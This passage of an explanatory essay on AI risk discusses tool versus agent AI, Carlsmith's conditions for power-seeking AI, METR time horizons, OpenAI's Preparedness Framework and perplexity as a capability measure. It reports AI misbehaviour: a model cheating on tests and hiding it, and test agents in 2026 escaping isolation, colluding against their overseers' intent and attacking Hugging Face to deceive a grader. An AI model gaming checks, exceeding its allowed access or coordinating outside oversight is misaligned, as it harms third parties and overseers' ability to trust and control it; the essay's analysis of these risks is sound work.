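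Their evidence includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it then hid what it had done. This supports the claim that training can lead a system to reach a rewarded result by unwanted means. The comparison with animals is less conclusive, because an AI that only predicts protein shapes has never had to survive in a world full of obstacles, as every animal does.

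Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the connection depends on how a system gets its abilities. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, he writes that language models acquire most of theirs by imitating human text, which helps explain why they often behave in recognizably human ways. He expects a later kind of AI, which nobody has built yet, to learn far more from trial and error and to pursue consequences ruthlessly unless researchers solve problems that are still open. If he is right, the mild behaviour of language models is poor evidence of how their successors will behave, and the tool AI objection holds for some capable machines but not the most capable ones.

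In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, instead expected advanced AI to take the form of many services that together could do everything a general superintelligence could. Each service would perform a bounded task, and developing new services would be one such task. A translation service, for example, might need extensive knowledge of the world, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given. Research could also speed up without any system rewriting itself, because some services would design better versions of others. Drexler saw recursive improvement as a property of the whole research process that didn't require any single agent to have it as a goal.

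Drexler accepted that people could build dangerous agents. The forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he writes that the importance of agent-focused concerns is "assumed, not debated". Other critics of the early argument have since adapted his position to language models. They accept that companies will build agents, but think most of the intelligence will come from very large models trained to predict fixed data, with a smaller amount of further training or software added to make them act. The large models would have no goals of their own, which should make the whole system easier to control.

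This is a reasonable description of how developers built the first language-model agents. It becomes less reassuring as they train the same models more heavily on long tasks, because that training changes the predictor too. The two sides disagree partly about whether a system can be very good at long tasks with obstacles and still give up when it should. An incident in the summer of 2026 provides some evidence on this.

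### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Agents in the test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model and said the models were operating under reduced safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), activities leading up to the breach began in May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.

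Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Each had the narrow assignment of breaking into one test program through one specified weakness and retrieving a piece of data as proof. Many of the assignments were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

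The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. OpenAI had not included a check on how they obtained it, but the agents believed that an automatic grader would perform one, so they looked for a way to deceive the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, and many recognized that this was outside their assignment.

The agents sought information, access to other computers and one another's help because these were useful for passing a test. They didn't need an ambition to take over the world. This is the instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described, applied to an ordinary goal. A narrow task limits what counts as success, but it limits the means only if the agent also respects limits on what it may do. The impossible assignments made this worse, since an agent that can't succeed never reaches the point at which it would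 naturally stop. According to a passage from OpenAI's technical report quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), the agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they put in more reasoning effort.

By the standard applied to Fabre's wasps, the agents were pursuing a goal, because they kept finding new approaches when earlier ones failed. But the goal seems to have been limited. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic grader. The agents' activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many of their runs ended and the attack had produced little that would help them fool the grader. An agent with an open-ended desire for power would have had reasons to continue.

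Some agents risked failing their own assignments to get information that could help only the others, which doesn't fit a simple desire to pass their own tests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra describes agents pressing one another to make such sacrifices and says they were often eager to help the group with no benefit to their own task. They may have learned this from human examples of cooperation or from training that rewarded teamwork, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose. Cotra personally considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That judgement concerns the agents' motives and coordination as well as their skill, and nobody has a scale for measuring it.

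The incident also can't show how often capable agents would behave like this. The agents were told to hack as part of the test, most of the activity came from one model, and that model was unavailable for experiments. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on other AI models to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it had not removed anything important to their conclusions without disclosing this. Commenters in a forum discussion questioned whether the investigation was independent enough. One of them also pointed out that an agent had recognized the activity as malicious and refused to join. However, over 90% of the 533 agents that were already communicating before the attack quickly took part.

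Drexler had argued that people could prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different designs, knowledge and tasks, and by restricting communication between them. OpenAI ran many copies of a few models on similar tasks, and its barriers failed. The attack therefore doesn't refute his claim that bounded services can be safe, but it shows that giving an agent a small job is not enough to make it a bounded service.

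## Agency and length of task as other signs of danger

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had small jobs, but they could plan, and they understood how access to other computers would help them. Some later writers on AI risk treat such abilities as separate conditions for danger, alongside capability. Others look at how long a task a system can carry out alone. OpenAI still bases many of its precautions on what a model can do.

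### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, restated the argument for catastrophe to suit machine learning. He avoided relying on utility functions, and he put less weight than earlier writers on recursive self-improvement or a single dominant AI. His first premise is that by 2070 people will be able to build, at an affordable price, systems that meet three conditions:

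- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with represents, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

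AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't a planner in this sense unless it chooses its words to advance some objective. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. Carlsmith doesn't require the objective to be open-ended or long-term, so an agent working on a single assignment could meet all three conditions.

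Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom wrote at length about capability but mostly assumed planning and strategic awareness. A seed AI searches for plans by design, and Omohundro's chess-playing robot already knows that people can turn it off. Bostrom counted planning as part of intelligence, so by his definition a very intelligent system almost has to plan.

Carlsmith also distinguished intelligence from optimization power in a note. He used "more intelligent than humans" to mean better at things like planning, learning and communicating. Under that definition, the claim that those abilities bring control over the world needs separate support. Yudkowsky called the notion of a powerful optimization process "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could affect all of humanity. Carlsmith had "yet to hear a good capability threshold that is both necessary *and* sufficient" for risk, and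 doubted that one exists. He deliberately set his own threshold low, and accepted that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

He gave a 65% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070 and about a 5% chance of catastrophe, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. On his original figures, catastrophe occurs in only about one in thirteen of the cases where the systems become feasible. In the rest, people may have little incentive to build them, engineers may give them acceptable objectives, or people may stop them in time.

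The three conditions also affect one another, because a planner may attempt more as it becomes more capable. Shulman had made this argument about the choice between attack and cooperation. Carlsmith gave the human example that most people won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

Carlsmith thought his abstractions were among the most likely places for the argument to go wrong. Training might produce a system that plans well but never considers plans that involve seizing power. He gave the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and has the bad objective of sending all the power to one town, but doesn't think of taking control of anything else to achieve it. Such a system would have to keep overlooking useful options that are available according to its own model of the world. Carlsmith thought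 this sounded delicate, though training that punishes visible power-seeking might achieve it.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds to his list the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that can tell the difference could behave well during tests for as long as that helped it, and testers who measured only its capability would not notice.

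### Why longer tasks might be more dangerous

Someone who asks an AI to sort a list can check the result before using it, but someone who asks it to run a factory for a month will see only a fraction of its decisions and may be unable to undo some of them. Suppose each step of a job has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing serious harm that nobody catches. If the steps are independent, ten of them carry a risk of about 1%, and a thousand carry a risk of about 63%. Splitting the thousand steps into a hundred short tasks gives people a hundred opportunities to inspect the work and stop it.

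A longer-term objective also changes which intermediate steps are useful. Carlsmith argued that a system pursuing results years away has time to gain power and use it. It might accept a temporary setback, such as behaving as its makers wish until they deploy it. A system whose objective ends the same day would gain little by waiting.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, compared work with short-term and long-term goals. People can judge a piece of software or a bridge design on its own merits, but can't judge a company's strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. They expected most of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals. Humans would have these systems too, so an AI with long-term plans of its own would face people helped by AI engineers, hackers and researchers.

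Barak and Edelman also doubted that greater intelligence would help much with long-range strategy, because the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead. They imagined one firm with a human chief executive and AI advisers, and another run entirely by AI. The AI executive might recommend something like a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. They thought few boards would agree to follow such a strategy blindly to the end.

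Barak and Edelman's evidence includes cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 but earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman took this as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on cognitive skill. But in the same data, the average for chief executives rises with company size, from 5.8 at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 in the middle group and 6.7 in the largest, which fits the opposite view at least as well. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

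### Harm in a short task

Carlsmith pointed out that a very capable system can do a lot of harm even under a short deadline, and that a deadline that is safe today may become unsafe as systems get more done in the same time. He thought specialised systems could be dangerous too. A system good at hacking could copy itself onto many computers, and one good at biology could design a new virus.

A virus design is a bounded product that an AI can finish and hand over. If a malicious person asks for it, there is no protection in the task being short or in a human having specified it. Limits on task length are therefore better suited to preventing an AI's own plans from going wrong than to preventing misuse. Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people at hacking. They hoped that people would use short-term AI to build software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would also help against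 human attackers.

"Length" can also mean several things: how long a person would need for the task, how long the machine runs, or how far ahead its objective reaches. Running time matters to a supervisor, because a job that takes a person two weeks might take a fast machine an hour, leaving only that hour to intervene. Carlsmith's argument about patience depends on how far ahead the objective reaches. A system could run for a month on a calculation with no objective beyond the answer, or for an hour on the first step of a ten-year plan.

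Long tasks also require capability. Suppose a system completes each step correctly 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job. It has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. A system that can recover from mistakes can finish even longer jobs. The length of task a system can complete is therefore partly a measure of its reliability, which is a capability.

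Carlsmith doubted that people would keep AI to short tasks. People have long-term aims, and they will want to automate running companies and managing experiments. Training on tasks with many steps may also give systems longer-term objectives, even if no one intends it. People could stay involved and assign the work in small pieces, but competitors who didn't would probably work faster.

### METR's time horizon

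METR has developed the best-known measure of task length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, based on more than a hundred software tasks.

Its researchers first timed people with relevant expertise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new, shorter ones. METR then has each model attempt each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

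*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Then *b* is 1 and the 50% horizon is four hours, but the 80% horizon is only one hour. A model with a horizon of four hours is therefore not one that anybody can trust with half a day's work.

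Measuring a task by how long it takes a person avoids a problem with Yudkowsky's measure. Printing ten million identical digits scores almost ten million bits on his measure, but a programmer can do it in about a minute, so it would count as a very short task. However, a task's difficulty for people may not match its difficulty for machines.

In the 2025 paper, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with horizons doubling every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but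 warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

When the test tasks are too short for a model, a small change in its results can change its estimated time horizon a lot. Suppose the longest tasks take sixteen hours, and a model completes 80% of the one-hour tasks and 60% of the longest ones. Extending the fitted curve until it reaches 50% gives a horizon of about 50 hours. If there are twenty tasks of the longest length, one more success would raise the model's score on them to 65% and its horizon to about 150 hours. To measure such a model well, METR would need many more long tasks and people willing to spend days on each.

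METR built the time horizon to express AI capabilities in human terms, so using it to measure danger requires a further inference. METR's software tasks don't test whether an agent could achieve its goals despite people trying to stop it. A long time horizon also doesn't show whether an agent would take a harmful shortcut, or what hundreds of agents might do together, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

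The right success rate for judging danger also depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only a small chance of success on each attempt, since twenty independent attempts with a 5% chance each have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An AI that people would shut down after one failed attempt would need a much higher success rate. A time horizon measured at a 50% success rate could understate the danger in the first case and overstate it in the second.

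### Thresholds in particular domains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases precautions on a model's capability in three domains, each with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". It addresses harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches "High" needs strong security during development and, where the domain calls for them, safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

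| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without people when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
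| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research better than human scientists, or lets OpenAI achieve a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI avoids part of the baseline problem in Yudkowsky's measure by using fixed years as baselines. It compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, and the model's effect on research to what OpenAI's staff could do in 2024. This keeps the standard from shifting as everyone gets better tools, but the comparison becomes less informative about how much danger one more model adds.

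In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. After more tests, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

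Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The framework had called for a halt to development at the Critical level only until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards, so reaching that level did not permanently rule out a release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the protections might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

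The designation concerned Astra's capabilities. OpenAI wrote that Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a company that waited for a model to misbehave before taking precautions would not have had the attack as a reason to restrict Astra. Still, a company could miss a less capable model that was more inclined to attack if it looked only at capability.

The framework gives a limited role to agency and length of task. "Long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that amounts to a serious threat, is a research category with no thresholds of its own. It matters mainly when a model has already reached High or Critical in one of the three domains, in which case OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. A model that can work alone for weeks but can't do anything especially dangerous therefore triggers few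 precautions. Two other research categories, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, cover a model's propensity to do these things as well as its ability.

The framework also warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might break out of its test environment or evade monitoring, and so weaken OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The warning resembles Bostrom's view that one superpower can help a system obtain the others, and it is a good reason to consider abilities in combination.

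OpenAI has begun to revise this approach. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's aims, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring.

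### A single measure for all domains

In November, OpenAI also proposed going back to something more like a single quantity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommended *perplexity* as a measure that AI developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text, in data it was not trained on, and a lower score is better. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

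Pachocki reported the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test data. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could converse fluently. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could usefully reason step by step. OpenAI's newer models score below 0.8 and have shown striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He wrote that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

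Log-perplexity and Yudkowsky's bits both use the logarithm of a probability. Yudkowsky asked how improbable a system's results would be without the system, whereas perplexity depends on the probability the model assigned to the text. A model could therefore predict text very well without steering anything. Pachocki defends log-perplexity on the empirical grounds that better predictors have so far turned out to be more capable once engineers trained them further.

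Mint's *Explained* lists several difficulties that he acknowledged. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also leaves out improvements made after the initial training, such as step-by-step reasoning, which can greatly increase a model's abilities. Two systems built on the same base model could therefore have the same score but pose very different dangers.

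Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is inherently unpredictable. A fall from 0.91 to 0.80 removes about half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.7, but only about a quarter if it is 0.5. Near that lowest score, small improvements might bring large gains in ability, so a limit that looked cautious could be very unsafe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one of several measures. He quoted a METR employee who was unsure it was the right basis for pacing AI development but preferred it to measuring computing power, because developers have learned to get much more out of the same hardware.

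A threshold in one domain is easier to act on than a general one. If tests show that a model can carry out new kinds of cyberattack, its developer knows what to monitor and which functions to withhold. But such tests find only the dangers someone thought to test for. A general measure can indicate that a model may have new abilities, though it can't identify them or show whether they are harmful. A limit on general capability would hold back medical research and other useful work along with the dangerous abilities. The two approaches work best together, and OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

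OpenAI has one reason for wanting a general limit that is not in the early argument. *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, giving an AI the right goals would not make great capability acceptable, because people could still lose their say over the future.

However, OpenAI suggested that passing the first limit should require people to be able to monitor the model well enough, which depends on more than the model's capability. The company's example is a model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. Two models could have the same perplexity and the same score on every test of hacking but differ greatly in how well people can monitor them.
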